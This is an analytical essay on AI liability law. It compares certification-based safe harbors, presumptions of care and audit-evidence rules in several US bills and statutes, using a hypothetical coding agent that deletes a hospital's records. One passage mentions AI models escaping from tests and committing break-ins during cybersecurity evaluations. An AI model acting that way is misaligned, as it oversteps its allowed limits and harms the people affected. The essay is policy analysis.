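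The presumption most likely shifted only the burden of producing evidence, because introducing contrary evidence was enough to defeat it. But the amendment didn't say which burden it shifted, and California generally shifts the burden of proof when a presumption serves a public policy beyond simplifying trials. A developer could have argued that encouraging certification is such a policy. The word "finds" also creates some doubt, since it might require the judge to believe the contrary evidence and not merely see that it points the other way. Still, a court would probably have followed the amendment's specific instruction on how to overcome the presumption.

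The choice of presumption would have made little difference to the hospital, because a plaintiff in an ordinary negligence case already has both burdens on the question of care. The hospital would have needed the email and the expert even if the developer had no certificate. Once it introduced them, the weaker presumption would have disappeared. The stronger one would have required the hospital to persuade the jury that the developer was careless, which it had to do anyway.

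A presumption of care could matter more when another rule favors the plaintiff. California presumes that a defendant was careless if it broke a safety statute and so caused the type of injury the statute is meant to prevent. A certified developer in that position would also have been presumed careful, and the amendment did not specify which presumption should prevail. Jurors might also be impressed to hear that the law presumes a developer careful, although under the weaker kind of presumption they should not hear this once the plaintiff has produced contrary evidence.

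### SB 813's five versions

The table shows what each version would have meant for the hospital's lawsuit.

| Version | Effect of a certificate or audit in court | How the hospital could respond |
|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | Complete affirmative defense | Dispute the certificate or prove intentional misconduct |
| April and May 2025 | Rebuttable presumption of care | Introduce the email and the expert's evidence |
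| June 2026 | No stated effect | Sue as usual |
| July 2026 amendments | An audit of the system or model is relevant but not conclusive | Prove negligence and dispute the weight of the audit |
| Enacted, September 2026 | An audit is relevant but not conclusive | Prove negligence and dispute the weight of the audit |

The March 2025 version made an exception only for intentional misconduct. It would have defeated the hospital's negligence claim and a recklessness claim, which even Ball's proposal would have allowed. The California Senate Judiciary Committee called the result "near total immunity".

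The defense also protected anyone else sued over the certified model. The committee imagined a company that buys a certified driving system, notices serious safety problems, and puts the cars on public streets anyway. If one of the cars killed a pedestrian, the family could not recover damages from either the developer or the company. In the hospital case, a patient might have a severe reaction because the deleted records included a drug allergy. On the committee's reading, the hospital could also have relied on the agent's certificate, even if it had been careless in giving the agent access to the backups.

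The timing rule was just as generous, since the defense depended only on whether the model had a certificate when the injury happened. Three advocacy groups gave the example of an armed AI drone that accidentally brings down a passenger plane. The developer would have kept its protection even if the certifier had already begun decertification and the attorney general had moved to remove the certifier. The committee noted that the bill's only penalty for a certifier's misconduct was revoking its designation.

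In April the committee and McNerney replaced the defense with the presumption. They also limited the benefit to developers, so a careless fleet operator or hospital would have had no protection. The May 1 text referred to "reasonable care" instead of "due care", with no obvious change in meaning.

The California Senate Committee on Appropriations warned that the presumption might increase court costs, partly by encouraging people to bring claims they otherwise would not. It put the staff cost of an eight-hour court day at about $10,500. It's hard to see why a presumption in favor of developers would attract plaintiffs. Extra court time is more likely to come from arguments over which model a certificate covered and whether the plaintiff had overcome the presumption.

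The presumption was gone by the summer of 2026. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *California Artificial Intelligence Standards and Safety Commission* (2026) describes the June 16 text, which would have created a state commission to write audit standards. The committee lists no benefit in lawsuits for a company that passed an audit. Under the closest provision, failing to comply with a standard would not by itself make a company liable. That would protect companies whether or not they followed the standards, so it would give them no reason to seek an audit.

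The committee's amendments for its July 1 hearing again included a benefit. In a lawsuit over harm from AI, the fact that an audit "has been performed on the system or model" under a published standard would be relevant but not conclusive. The committee presented this as one of several responses to stakeholder feedback and did not say who had asked for it.

The enacted clause, section 8898.4(b), drops the words "on the system or model", according to the text that GovBuddy reproduces. An audit is still relevant but not conclusive, and it must follow a standard "identified under this chapter". Under the July wording, the developer would have needed an audit of the coding agent. Read literally, the enacted wording would also cover an audit of the developer's general controls, or even of a different product. A judge could still decide that an audit of an unrelated chatbot has nothing to do with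 the hospital's records, but the hospital would have to argue that with little help from the statute.

"Published" also became "identified", which makes it unclear which standards qualify. The law requires the Government Operations Agency to "identify and consider" existing standards when it writes its criteria for IVOs, so a standard that the agency considered and rejected would arguably count as identified. The agency could avoid much of this uncertainty by publishing a list of the standards it accepts.

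### What the enacted clause adds

The Consumer Attorneys of California, which represents plaintiffs' lawyers, opposed the March 2025 bill, arguing in part that courts didn't need it. The group said that judges and juries already consider whether a defendant followed industry standards, so a company that followed a certifier's good standards could argue that doing so satisfied its duty of care. It added that injured people should not lose their claims because a certifier set poor standards.

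The enacted clause mostly restates this position. As before SB 813, the developer in a negligence case can tell the jury about a relevant audit, and the hospital can answer that the audit missed the important test.

Evidence is relevant if it has any tendency to make a disputed fact more or less likely, which is a low standard. Like Connecticut's rule, the clause prevents the hospital from arguing that a qualifying audit doesn't meet it. But judges can still exclude relevant evidence that is likely to mislead a jury. The clause also covers only the fact that an audit took place. If the developer wants the jury to read the auditor's report, it may still have to bring the auditor to court to explain and defend it.

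The effect could be larger in strict product liability cases, where the plaintiff must show a defect but not carelessness. California judges have been more reluctant to admit evidence of industry practice in these cases, because a manufacturer can follow accepted practice and still sell a defective product. The clause covers any "action" alleging harm from AI, so a developer could argue that the legislature has made audits relevant in these cases too, which may be the clause's most useful effect for developers. A court might read the clause more narrowly, reasoning that an audit of internal controls has little bearing on whether a product is defective.

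The two states may also differ on government lawsuits. Connecticut bars evidence of verification in cases brought by the state, subject to its loosely drafted disqualification rule. California's clause has no such limit, so a developer could use an audit as evidence when the attorney general sues.

The clause also helps the hospital, because the developer can't ask the judge to treat an audit as settling the case. But the law says it does not create liability "solely" for failure to comply with a standard, so the hospital could not win just by showing that the developer departed from one. It could still use the departure as part of its case.

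The clause will probably matter most because of the standards that the agency identifies. A jury may give more weight to a standard that a state agency has examined than to one that the developer chose. The law requires the agency to state prominently that it isn't endorsing any AI system or model, which should reduce that effect. A developer also can't rely on the clause until the agency identifies a standard for an auditor to apply.

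### Ohio's stronger presumption

The Ohio General Assembly's *H. B. No. 628* uses the term "rebuttable presumption" for a much stronger protection. The bill would have the state attorney general license IVOs to verify AI models and applications, though verification would be optional. *H.B. 628 Bill Analysis* (Maisva, 2026), written for the legislature's research staff, lists only one action on the bill as of late February 2026, its introduction on December 11, 2025.

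A defendant would have a presumption "against liability" if it met three conditions. First, an IVO had verified the model or application, and the verification was in force when the injury happened. Second, the injury arose from a risk that the IVO was licensed to verify and did verify. Third, if the IVO's license covered only part of the AI market, the product belonged to that part. This presumption is broader than a presumption of due care because it isn't limited to claims about carelessness.

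To overcome the presumption, the plaintiff would have to prove that the defendant did at least one of the following:

- engaged in intentional, willful or reckless misconduct;
- obtained the verification through important misstatements or omissions;
- failed to do what it had told the IVO it would do;
- failed to meet an express condition of the verification;
- withheld newly identified risks or other information that the IVO required;
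- failed to carry out a corrective action that the IVO had ordered.

The plaintiff would also have to prove that this conduct was a proximate cause of the injury, meaning a cause close enough for the law to hold the defendant responsible. The bill requires clear and convincing evidence of both the conduct and the causation, a higher standard than the usual "more likely than not". If the jury thought there was a 60 percent chance that the developer had misled its IVO, the hospital would win that point under the usual standard but lose it under the bill's.

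Ordinary negligence isn't one of the listed faults. Even if the hospital proved that a careful firm would have run the test, it would lose unless it also proved a listed fault. This is close to immunity for a defendant that was merely careless and kept its commitments to the IVO. The same evidence would have rebutted California's April 2025 presumption.

The skipped test would matter if the developer had promised the IVO to run it, or if the IVO had made it an express condition. The hospital's case would then depend on the correspondence between the developer and the IVO, which the hospital would have to obtain through the court. Developers would have a reason to keep their commitments, but also to promise as little as possible. To protect the public, the IVO would have to insist on specific written conditions, because a general requirement to test "appropriately" would be difficult to enforce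 in court.

Like SB 813's March 2025 text, the Ohio bill also fails to limit the presumption to developers. Most of the listed faults concern dealings with the IVO. A hospital that carelessly gave a verified agent too much access may never have dealt with the IVO, so an injured patient might have to prove that the hospital was reckless.

The attorney general would have to revoke an IVO's license if a model it verified caused a material harm of the kind it was supposed to prevent, unless the public interest required giving the IVO a chance to fix the problem first. Revoking the license would not restore the hospital's claim, because the presumption depends on whether verification was in force at the time of the injury.

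### Immunity in exchange for publication

Two other bills offer developers stronger protection without requiring an outside certifier. The first is the U.S. Congress' *Responsible Innovation and Safe Expertise Act of 2025* (2025), or RISE Act, which Senator Cynthia Lummis introduced in June 2025. AIP's *Responsible Innovation and Safe Expertise (RISE) Act of 2025* (2025) lists no action on the bill after its introduction.

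The bill concerns licensed professionals, such as doctors and lawyers, who use AI products in work for clients. A developer would be immune from civil liability for its product's errors in that work if it had published a model card and a model specification before release and kept both up to date. The model card describes the training data, tests, intended uses and limitations, and the model specification contains the instructions that shape the model's behavior. The developer would also have to give professionals clear documentation of known limitations and ways the product can fail.

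Immunity would not cover recklessness or willful misconduct. The developer would have 30 days to update its documents after releasing a new version or discovering an important new way for the product to fail. A developer that missed the deadline would lose immunity only if the missing update caused the harm. Suppose a developer learns in March that its diagnostic tool misses a certain type of tumor, and still hasn't warned doctors in May. A patient whose tumor the tool missed in May might be able to sue, if a warning would have led the doctor to check. A patient whose tumor was missed in mid-March probably could not, because the developer still had time to publish the update.

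The Office of Senator Cynthia Lummis, in *Lummis Introduces AI Legislation to Foster Development & Strengthen Professional Responsibility* (2025), denies that this is blanket immunity and emphasizes that professionals remain responsible for their advice. The patient could therefore sue the doctor, which would help if the doctor should have caught the error. But if a careful doctor would have relied on the tool, the doctor wasn't negligent and the developer is immune, so the patient may recover nothing.

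The RISE Act probably would not cover the case of the hospital with the lost records. The engineers who ran its coding agent may not hold a professional license, and they were working for their employer, not for a client in the bill's sense. The developer would then face an ordinary negligence claim. If the bill did apply, it would override state tort law on the claims it covers, except those based on fraud, knowing misrepresentation or uses outside professional work.

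Illinois SB 3444, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (2026), addresses only disasters. A frontier developer would not be liable for "critical harms" unless it caused them intentionally or recklessly. A critical harm means the death or serious injury of at least 100 people, or at least $1 billion in property damage. It must also involve either a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or an AI model that, without meaningful human intervention, does something that would be a crime if a person did it.

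To qualify, the developer would publish a safety protocol, follow it before releasing the model, and publish a report summarizing its safety assessments. The developer must state in the protocol whether and how it will use outside assessors, but the bill doesn't require it to use any. It could also qualify in other ways, such as by producing a similar protocol and agreeing to follow the European Union's safety and security requirements for AI.

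The hospital's $40 million loss is far below SB 3444's $1 billion threshold, so the bill would not protect the developer. If the same fault destroyed records at enough hospitals to cause $1 billion in damage, and the agent's conduct met the other conditions, the developer might owe nothing. Skipping the test would matter if the developer's protocol included it, because the developer would then have failed to follow the protocol, but a developer that had never promised the test could keep its protection. The bill therefore removes compensation for negligence only in the largest accidents, where victims are least likely to have enough insurance. Its supporters could reply that these accidents could also bankrupt a developer, though a cap on liability would address that risk and still leave victims some compensation.

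OpenAI supported the bill, according to PPC Land's *OpenAI backs Illinois bill shielding AI firms from mass casualty liability* (2026). The bill did not pass the Illinois Senate in the spring session. The bill's status page, the Illinois General Assembly's *SB3444* (2026), lists several extended deadlines and then the bill's return to the Assignments Committee on May 22, 2026.

### Defenses that apply only in government cases

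The defenses that Texas and Utah have enacted would not affect the hospital's lawsuit. The Texas Legislature's *Business and Commerce Code* (2025) contains the state's AI act, which took effect on January 1, 2026. The attorney general enforces the act, agencies that license professionals have a limited role, and private plaintiffs cannot sue under it. The act prohibits conduct such as building an AI system intended to encourage people to harm themselves. It does not cover the accidental deletion of hospital records, so the hospital would sue under ordinary Texas tort law, where the act's defenses would not apply.

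The act presumes that every defendant used "reasonable care as required under this chapter". A company doesn't need a certificate, an audit or even a written policy to benefit, so the presumption gives companies no incentive to do safety work. It may also seldom matter, because most of the act's prohibitions for private companies depend on intent rather than care.

The act protects a defendant that discovers its own violation in one of several ways. One is an internal review, if the company substantially complies with the generative AI risk management framework from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency, or with another recognized framework. A company that fully complies but never discovers the violation has no defense under this clause. Jackson Walker's *Texas 89th Legislature*, a law firm's summary, overstates the protection by presenting substantial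 compliance with the NIST framework as a defense in its own right.

Companies may not need the framework, because the statute also protects a defendant that discovers a violation through testing or through feedback from anyone who believes a violation has occurred. If the statute is read literally, a customer's complaint would be enough. Nobody outside a company has to check whether the company complies with the framework, unless the attorney general disputes its compliance in court. Separately, a company can avoid a lawsuit by correcting a violation within 60 days of the attorney general's notice.

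Colorado's 2024 AI act, as first enacted, linked protection more closely to safety work. In cases brought by the attorney general, the act presumed a developer had used reasonable care only if the developer had complied with the act's duties. It also offered a defense to a company that discovered and corrected a violation and otherwise followed the NIST framework or an equivalent. Legislators postponed the act in 2025 before it took effect, so the 2024 wording is useful for comparison with Texas but not as a guide to current Colorado law.

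Utah's defense covers suppliers of mental health chatbots, which hold conversations similar to those between a patient and a therapist. The Utah Legislature's *Artificial Intelligence Amendments* (2025) took effect in May 2025. Its opening summary refers to "rebuttable presumptions", but its operative text creates an affirmative defense, so the supplier has to prove that it qualifies. Counsel Stack's *Mental health chatbots* reproduces the same wording from the state code.

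The supplier must have written a safety policy, put it into practice, filed it with the state, and complied with all of it at the time of the alleged violation. It must also keep records of the chatbot's underlying models, training data and safety work. The policy must describe how the supplier involves licensed therapists in development, how it responds to immediate danger, and how it regularly tests the chatbot to ensure that it poses no greater risk to a user than therapy with a licensed human. This comparison is demanding because the supplier needs to know how often human therapy causes harm as well as how often the chatbot does.

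The state receives the policy and may charge a fee, but the law does not require an official to approve it. Regular reviews of the chatbot "may include internal or external audits", so a supplier can use its own staff. An outsider might not examine the policy closely until the supplier relies on it in a case.

The defense applies only to alleged violations of two provisions of Utah's professional licensing law, on unlawful and unprofessional conduct. It could help a supplier accused of practicing therapy without a license, but not one sued by a user over an injury caused by the chatbot's bad advice. In that kind of lawsuit, the supplier could still offer its policy and test records as evidence that it had been careful.

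## Whether a liability limit weakens care

A liability limit takes something away from people who get hurt, so its supporters have to show what the public receives in return. Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, makes the fullest case for the trade. It rests on four claims:

- Nobody can predict how courts will treat harm from AI.
- This uncertainty discourages useful work, or leaves developers with little idea of how careful to be.
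- Certifiers would get developers to take more care than the threat of lawsuits does.
- The legal benefit is large enough to attract the developers whose models could do serious damage.

The claim about care matters most. If certifiers are no better than lawsuits at making developers careful, a liability limit gives developers more predictability but leaves the people they injure worse off.

The paper offers developers less protection than Ball's newsletter did. Its safe harbor covers only harm from misuse by other people, such as a customer using a model to commit fraud. A developer would still be liable if its model escaped from a test and defrauded strangers, so the safe harbor would not have covered the break-ins during cybersecurity evaluations in 2026. The hospital that lost its records could probably still sue, because its coding agent malfunctioned and nobody misused it.

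### How uncertain is liability?

Ball accepts that tort law almost certainly applies to some AI harms already, but he says nobody knows how. Most tort cases end in dismissal or settlement, so few produce a ruling that could guide later courts, and juries have awarded very different sums for similar injuries. Negligence also depends on whether the harm was reasonably foreseeable. Ball thinks this test is hard to apply to AI because people use intelligence for everything they do, so it's unclear which uses of an intelligent machine its developer could not have foreseen.

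Plaintiffs also tend to sue whoever has the most money. Ball's example is Manus, a Chinese startup's AI agent that ran on models from Alibaba and the American developer Anthropic. If a business used Manus in a way that hurt someone, Anthropic would be the easiest target for a lawsuit, however small its part in the harm.

Federal officials heard similar complaints. *Liability Rules and Standards* (2024), from the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), reported that people throughout the industry wanted to know how the law would divide responsibility among developers, deployers and auditors. The agency left the answer to courts, other agencies and legislatures. *Congress Should Pass AI Law to Reassure the Public* (Schonander and MacCarthy, 2026) reports that defamation and wrongful death cases against AI companies are already under way and that one has settled. A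 settlement sets no precedent, which lends some support to Ball's point.

Existing law may still give developers more guidance than he suggests, because courts already consider industry standards. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) includes voluntary standards among these, such as the NIST risk management framework. But that guidance has limits. In one of the paper's examples, a court in 1932 faulted a tugboat's owner for not having a working radio receiver aboard, even though most tugboats had none. An AI developer that followed every common practice could be faulted in the same way.

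The uncertainty is therefore real, but court rulings would resolve some of it. Ball himself praises the common law for adapting to harms as they appear. A safe harbor would keep many cases out of court and so delay the rulings that would clarify the law.

### What uncertainty does to developers

Ball's main historical evidence is the American insurance crisis of the 1980s. Makers of vaccines, aircraft and sports equipment, day care providers, and town governments could not afford insurance or, in some cases, could not buy it at all. Ball blames the unpredictability of tort law. In AI, he fears that one bad ruling could set American developers back by months while they compete with China.

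Frontier AI developers don't seem to have made a similar retreat so far. The largest have kept releasing more capable models while wrongful death suits are pending. Ball has a stronger argument about open-weight models, which anyone can download and alter. A developer can always put tighter safeguards on a closed model, so a plaintiff could always point to a precaution that the open-weight developer didn't take. Negligence law might then work like strict liability. But open-weight developers would also be difficult to certify, because users can remove their models' safeguards.

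Ball also compares AI developers with telephone and power companies, which don't pay when customers use their services to commit crimes. He imagines a world of ape-like people in which someone discovers a spring whose water gives drinkers human intelligence. Most people would say that the person who sells the water shouldn't be liable for everything the drinkers ever do. But the comparison with utilities gives limited support to a voluntary scheme. As Ball acknowledges, many of the protected industries are among the most heavily regulated in the country, and a power company can't opt out of its regulation.

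Online platforms are a less favorable precedent for limiting liability. Section 230, a 1996 federal law, generally shields them from liability for what their users post. Schonander and MacCarthy accept the common view that the law made the modern internet possible, but they also blame it for letting platforms become sources of disinformation and a danger to children's mental health. They urge Congress not to repeat the mistake with AI. Theirs is a broad historical judgment, and nobody can observe how platforms would have behaved if they had been liable.

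Ball also complains that victims receive only about half of the compensation that tort litigation produces, with the rest going to lawyers and administration. The federal program for people injured by vaccines delivers about 85 percent. This is a good reason to compensate people in some other way, but Ball's proposal contains no compensation fund. A victim who could not sue the developer would have to recover from whoever misused the model, who may be penniless or impossible to find.

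Uncertainty can also distort care even when it doesn't stop work. A developer that can't predict what a jury will expect may take precautions because they would look good in court, or do too little because it thinks a careless company has a fair chance of winning. Certification could help with both problems by specifying in advance what developers should do. Whether it would also make them more careful depends on their incentives once they are certified.

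### The committee's objection

The California Senate Judiciary Committee thought the March 2025 version of SB 813 would badly weaken developers' incentives to take care. Once certified, it argued, developers would have little financial reason to keep looking for new risks or to do more than the certificate required. The committee thought the bill would in effect cap safety efforts, whereas SB 1047, a vetoed 2024 bill, would have set a minimum by making developers of powerful models adopt safeguards.

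The committee also worried that the bill would give companies that use certified models a reason not to investigate the models' dangers. The bill made an exception only for intentional misconduct, and if a company knew about the dangers, a plaintiff might be able to show that it had caused the harm on purpose.

An example shows when the objection holds. Suppose a model has a 1 percent chance of causing $100 million of harm, and the developer can cut that chance to 0.5 percent by spending $300,000 on extra testing. On average, the testing would prevent $500,000 of harm (0.5 percent of $100 million), which is more than it costs.

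A developer that pays for all the harm it causes will test, because spending $0.3 million on testing saves it $0.5 million. A developer that is immune from liability saves nothing by testing, so it won't test. Under a presumption of care, whether the developer tests depends on the probability, *q*, that plaintiffs overcome the presumption and recover their losses. Testing then saves the developer *q* × $0.5 million, which exceeds $0.3 million only if *q* is greater than 0.6.

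| Rule | Average damages without the test | Average damages with it | Saving | Does the developer test? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pays for all harm | $1.0 million | $0.5 million | $0.5 million | Yes |
| Presumption, *q* = 0.8 | $0.8 million | $0.4 million | $0.4 million | Yes |
| Presumption, *q* = 0.4 | $0.4 million | $0.2 million | $0.2 million | No |
| Immunity | $0 | $0 | $0 | No |

The calculation assumes that the developer cares only about its average costs, that it can pay any award, and that every victim sues. It also assumes that the certifier doesn't require the test and that testing doesn't affect *q*. It leaves out legal fees and damage to the developer's reputation.

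That last assumption is the least realistic, because plaintiffs usually overcome a presumption of care by proving carelessness. If they would succeed 40 percent of the time against a developer that skipped the test, but never against one that ran it, skipping the test would cost the developer $0.4 million on average. Running it would cost $0.3 million and eliminate the damages, so the developer would test. Under these conditions, *q* has to exceed only 0.3.

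The effect on care therefore depends on what a plaintiff has to prove. Ohio's H.B. 628 would bring *q* close to zero for ordinary carelessness. Unless the IVO had required the test, this would weaken the incentive to run it almost as much as immunity would. California's April 2025 presumption was easy to rebut, so it would hardly have changed *q*. The evidence rules that Connecticut and California have enacted should also leave most of the incentive in place.

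### When the certifier requires the test

Supporters of the trade can reply that a competent certifier would insist on the test, so the developer would run it to keep the certificate. In the example, a fully liable developer would expect to spend $0.3 million on testing and $0.5 million on damages, or $0.8 million in total. A certified developer with immunity would spend $0.3 million on testing plus the cost of certification, so it would join if certification cost less than $0.5 million. Accidents would be no more frequent than under full liability.

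This works only for precautions that the certifier knows about. Suppose that six months after certification, the developer's engineers discover a $0.1 million change that would cut the chance of harm again, from 0.5 to 0.3 percent. The change would prevent $0.2 million of harm on average, so a fully liable developer would make it. An immune developer has no financial reason to do so, or to mention the change to a certifier that might require it.

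The committee's objection is strongest for dangers that a developer discovers first. Such dangers are likely to be common in frontier AI, because developers usually know their own models best. The committee argued that no certification process could anticipate every risk of a complex system that works in open-ended settings and keeps changing.

The nuclear industry has had a similar problem. Kierans and colleagues cite research which found that, before the 2011 Fukushima disaster, Japan's system for governing nuclear safety encouraged people to overlook "uncomfortable knowledge". Serious hazards persisted even though companies followed formal procedures.

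A scheme can reduce the problem by making protection depend on disclosure, as Ohio's bill would. The developer then has a reason to report the engineers' discovery if it thinks a plaintiff could later find the evidence. Reputation may help too. Ball expects frontier developers to depend heavily on their standing with corporate customers, and he thinks certification could matter more to them than an ordinary government fine.

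### Harm larger than the company

The case for certification over lawsuits is stronger when an accident would cost more than the developer owns. Suppose the developer in the example is worth $50 million. An accident would cost its victims $100 million, but the developer could lose only $50 million. Testing would then save it $0.25 million on average, less than the $0.3 million cost, so it would skip the test even under full liability. Any developer worth less than $60 million would do the same.

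Ball has made a similar argument about catastrophes. A catastrophe would destroy most AI developers except the largest technology companies, and he says companies in other industries tend to ignore risks of that size because planning for them seems pointless.

A certifier can require the test before an accident happens, when the developer can still afford it. Without a certificate, the $50 million developer would skip the test despite the threat of a lawsuit, and would expect to pay $0.5 million in damages. With one, it would pay $0.3 million for the test and nothing in damages, so it would seek certification if the other costs came to less than $0.2 million.

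By the same arithmetic, a developer worth $20 million would stay out. It expects to pay only $0.2 million in damages, so immunity is worth less to it than the price of the test. If certification is free, the scheme produces extra testing only from developers worth between $30 million and $60 million, because poorer developers don't join and richer ones would have tested anyway. If certification costs $0.3 million or more, the scheme produces no extra testing. Multiplying every amount by 100 moves the range to between $3 billion and $6 billion but doesn't change the pattern.

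A voluntary benefit is therefore a poor way to reach companies with little to lose. Compulsory insurance would reach them and leave money for victims. Kierans and colleagues prefer to link certification to a cap on liability, citing the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, which limits liability for nuclear accidents to the maximum insurance available to the industry. They say the Act shows how caps can persuade companies to adopt strict standards voluntarily. It is a weaker precedent than they suggest, because American reactor operators need a federal license whether or not they want the cap.

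Kierans and colleagues acknowledge that the cap does not reduce the risk of an accident. They note that nuclear operators remain liable for harm caused by outsiders if the operator's security was inadequate, and they would apply the same principle to AI. Ball would do nearly the opposite for certified developers, since his safe harbor covers misuse by outsiders.

### Ball's softer versions

Ball suggests several ways to weaken the safe harbor. It could apply in full only below a certain level of harm, such as $500 million of property damage or a set number of deaths. Above that level, the developer would get a rebuttable presumption of reasonable care or no protection.

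This would give large developers a reason to prevent disasters, but it would not change the result in the example, because $100 million is below the threshold. It would also bring back liability for the harms that smaller developers could not pay for. In practice, somebody would have to estimate the damage before a court had heard the case. Ball proposes that the statute name a neutral third party to make the estimate.

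Another option is to replace the safe harbor with a presumption for every claim. This could preserve most of the incentive to take care, depending on how hard the presumption was to overcome. Ball warns that some companies would then probably decline to join.

He has also raised the idea of making a developer retroactively liable for harm serious enough to get it decertified. The developer in the example would then test only if it expected an accident to lead to both decertification and a successful claim more than 60 percent of the time. For that to happen, decertification would have to be almost routine after a serious accident, and a certifier that depends on developers for its income might be slow to act. Retroactive liability would also remove much of the certainty the scheme is meant to give developers, because they would learn only after an accident whether they were protected.

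### Would the important developers join?

The reaction to SB 813 is a bad sign for participation. The March 2025 text offered near-immunity, yet the California Senate Judiciary Committee listed the California Chamber of Commerce, TechNet and Chamber of Progress, which all represent businesses, among the bill's opponents. The California Chamber complained that terms such as "heightened care" and "significant harm" had no objective criteria. It and TechNet also objected to how limited a role industry would have in the new certifiers. Trade associations sometimes oppose a bill that their members would later use, so this doesn't prove that developers would have stayed out.

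OpenAI's position is ambiguous. Its June 2026 blueprint for federal regulation said that liability rules should not provide "blanket safe harbors" from responsibility for severe harms. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026) points out that the blueprint doesn't settle whether a developer that complied with the rules would have a safe harbor or only evidence of due care. OpenAI also supported the conditional protection in Illinois SB 3444, so it may object only to unconditional protection.

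Ball sees voluntary participation as a market test in which developers could compare certification with lawsuits, which some people believe are both less burdensome and better at reducing harm. But the developers' choice would show only which system cost them less. In the example, a developer that would run the test under either system prefers immunity because its victims then bear the $0.5 million of expected harm. Participation could therefore be high without any improvement in safety.

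Some commenters to NTIA doubted that AI companies should have safe harbors from liability for harm their systems cause, and there was more support for protecting researchers who test those systems. One commenter, The Future Society, warned of "liability-washing", in which companies commission outside audits to escape liability.

### Anti-terrorism technology and the Las Vegas shooting

The SAFETY Act of 2002 is a close American precedent for the trade. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, Congress wanted companies to develop anti-terrorism products without fear of ruinous lawsuits. Sellers may apply to the Department of Homeland Security, which reviews the product or service and can approve it at one of three levels. Inside Government Contracts' *OSAI Issues Guidance on the Government Contractor Defense for Certified Anti-Terror Technologies* (2015) lists the levels as a developmental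 designation for products that still need testing, full designation, and designation with certification.

The seller of a designated product must carry liability insurance, and its liability is limited to the required coverage. *Terrorism Liability Protections Available Under the SAFETY Act*, a guide by the law firm Haynes Boone, describes the other benefits. Plaintiffs can't recover punitive damages, and they can recover for losses such as pain and distress only if they suffered physical harm. Each defendant pays only its own share of the damages, and the court reduces the award by what plaintiffs receive from other sources. Designation lasts for five to eight years, and the seller can renew it.

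Certification adds a presumption that the government contractor defense applies, which defeats a product liability claim. Under the U.S. Code (2023), plaintiffs can rebut this presumption only by showing fraud or willful misconduct in the seller's application. Proof of carelessness is not enough, so *q* would be close to zero in an ordinary negligence case. Designation alone leaves the seller liable up to the amount of its insurance, and its incentive to take care depends partly on whether insurers charge careful sellers less.

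The best-known dispute under the act followed the shooting in Las Vegas on October 1, 2017, when a gunman in the Mandalay Bay hotel killed 58 people at a concert. Victims accused the hotel's owner, MGM Resorts, of inadequate security. *MGM Asserts the Las Vegas Shooting Was an Act of Terrorism* (Pashkoff, 2018) reports that MGM responded in July 2018 by suing the victims in federal court, seeking a declaration that it wasn't liable because its main security provider, Contemporary Services Corporation, had approval under the act.

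MGM was trying to extend a contractor's certificate to the contractor's customer. ABA Journal's *MGM Resorts uses an obscure law to sue Las Vegas mass shooting* quotes Brian Finch, a Washington lawyer, who called the lawsuit the first test of the act in 15 years and thought MGM was reading the act too broadly. The department also had not designated the shooting a terrorist attack.

The litigation didn't resolve either point. Fortune's *MGM Resorts Reaches Las Vegas Shooting Settlement, Worth Up to $800 million* (2019) reported the agreement in October, and JD Supra says that MGM dismissed its suits after more than 18 months of private mediation. A judge approved the $800 million settlement in 2020, and MGM admitted no liability. JURIST's *MGM Resorts reach settlement with Las Vegas shooting victims* (2020) reports that MGM paid $49 million and its insurers paid $751 million, about 94 percent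 of the total.

The SAFETY Act therefore provides little evidence about whether approved sellers became less careful, because terrorist attacks are rare and courts have had few chances to apply its protections. Participation in the program is also hard to interpret. Haynes Boone presents approval as an advantage in winning contracts, and some sellers may apply mainly for that reason. But the MGM dispute shows that a defendant will try to claim protection under another company's certificate if the statute arguably allows it. AI legislation should state clearly whether a developer's certificate protects the companies that use its model.

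### Data security, doctors and drugs

Ohio's Data Protection Act of 2018 offers a different kind of protection, an affirmative defense to tort claims that blame a data breach on a business's poor security. To qualify, the business must have written a cybersecurity program, followed it, and kept it reasonably in line with a recognized framework, such as NIST's. If the framework changes, the business has a year to update its program. Utah enacted a similar defense in 2021. Connecticut's law, enacted the same year, protects qualifying businesses only from punitive damages.

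None of these laws requires an outside certifier. The business has to prove in court that it followed the framework, so a company that skipped a required precaution risks losing its defense. Under SB 813's March 2025 text, a developer needed only a valid certificate. The Ohio approach preserves more of the incentive to take care, but a business can't be sure of its defense until a court has examined its program. Selection effects make it difficult to tell whether these laws have reduced breaches.

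Research on medical malpractice gives some idea of how much a safe harbor might change. Allen Kachalia and colleagues, in *Greatest impact of safe harbor rule may be to improve patient safety* (2014), reviewed 266 closed claims in Oregon from 2002 to 2009. They estimated that a law protecting doctors who followed designated guidelines would have changed the outcome in the doctor's favor in only 1 percent of the claims, or about three. One likely reason is that guidelines often don't cover the part of the treatment that the patient complains about.

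EMRA's *Creating Safe Harbors*, from an association of emergency medicine residents, mentions an Oregon pilot study that projected liability costs would fall by more than 5 percent. Both figures could be right, because a few expensive claims can account for a large share of costs, but the savings are modest either way. Kachalia and colleagues argue that patients could still benefit if the protection persuaded more doctors to follow the guidelines, but their review of old claims could not test whether it would.

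The Oregon result suggests that if AI certifiers examine a short list of risks and most lawsuits concern something else, a safe harbor for the listed risks will do little damage to deterrence but will also give developers little reason to join.

A 1995 Michigan law gave drug companies much stronger protection. A manufacturer was generally not liable for injuries from a drug that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had approved, if the drug and its label complied with that approval. The law made exceptions for companies that bribed officials or withheld required information from the FDA. In 2004, however, a federal appeals court held that plaintiffs could not use the exception for withheld information unless the FDA itself had found fraud. An exception for developers that deceive their certifier may therefore protect victims less than it appears to.

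Michigan repealed the shield in 2023. Its history is weak evidence of whether immunity made drug companies careless, because they sold the same drugs across the country and could still be sued in other states. FDA approval was also compulsory, so the shield did not reward companies for volunteering. Like drug companies, AI developers sell nationwide, so a liability limit in one state would weaken their incentive to take care by less than the worked example suggests, as long as people injured elsewhere could still sue.

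## Faster review and fewer inspections

A liability benefit is worth something to a developer only if somebody might sue it. Regulators can offer benefits that a developer would notice sooner, because they approve products, inspect companies, collect reports and impose fines. Governments have tried four kinds:

- Faster review: the regulator decides sooner whether a product may go on sale, or asks for less evidence first.
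- Lower inspection priority: officials skip routine visits but still come after an accident or a complaint.
- Lighter reporting: the company files fewer or shorter reports.
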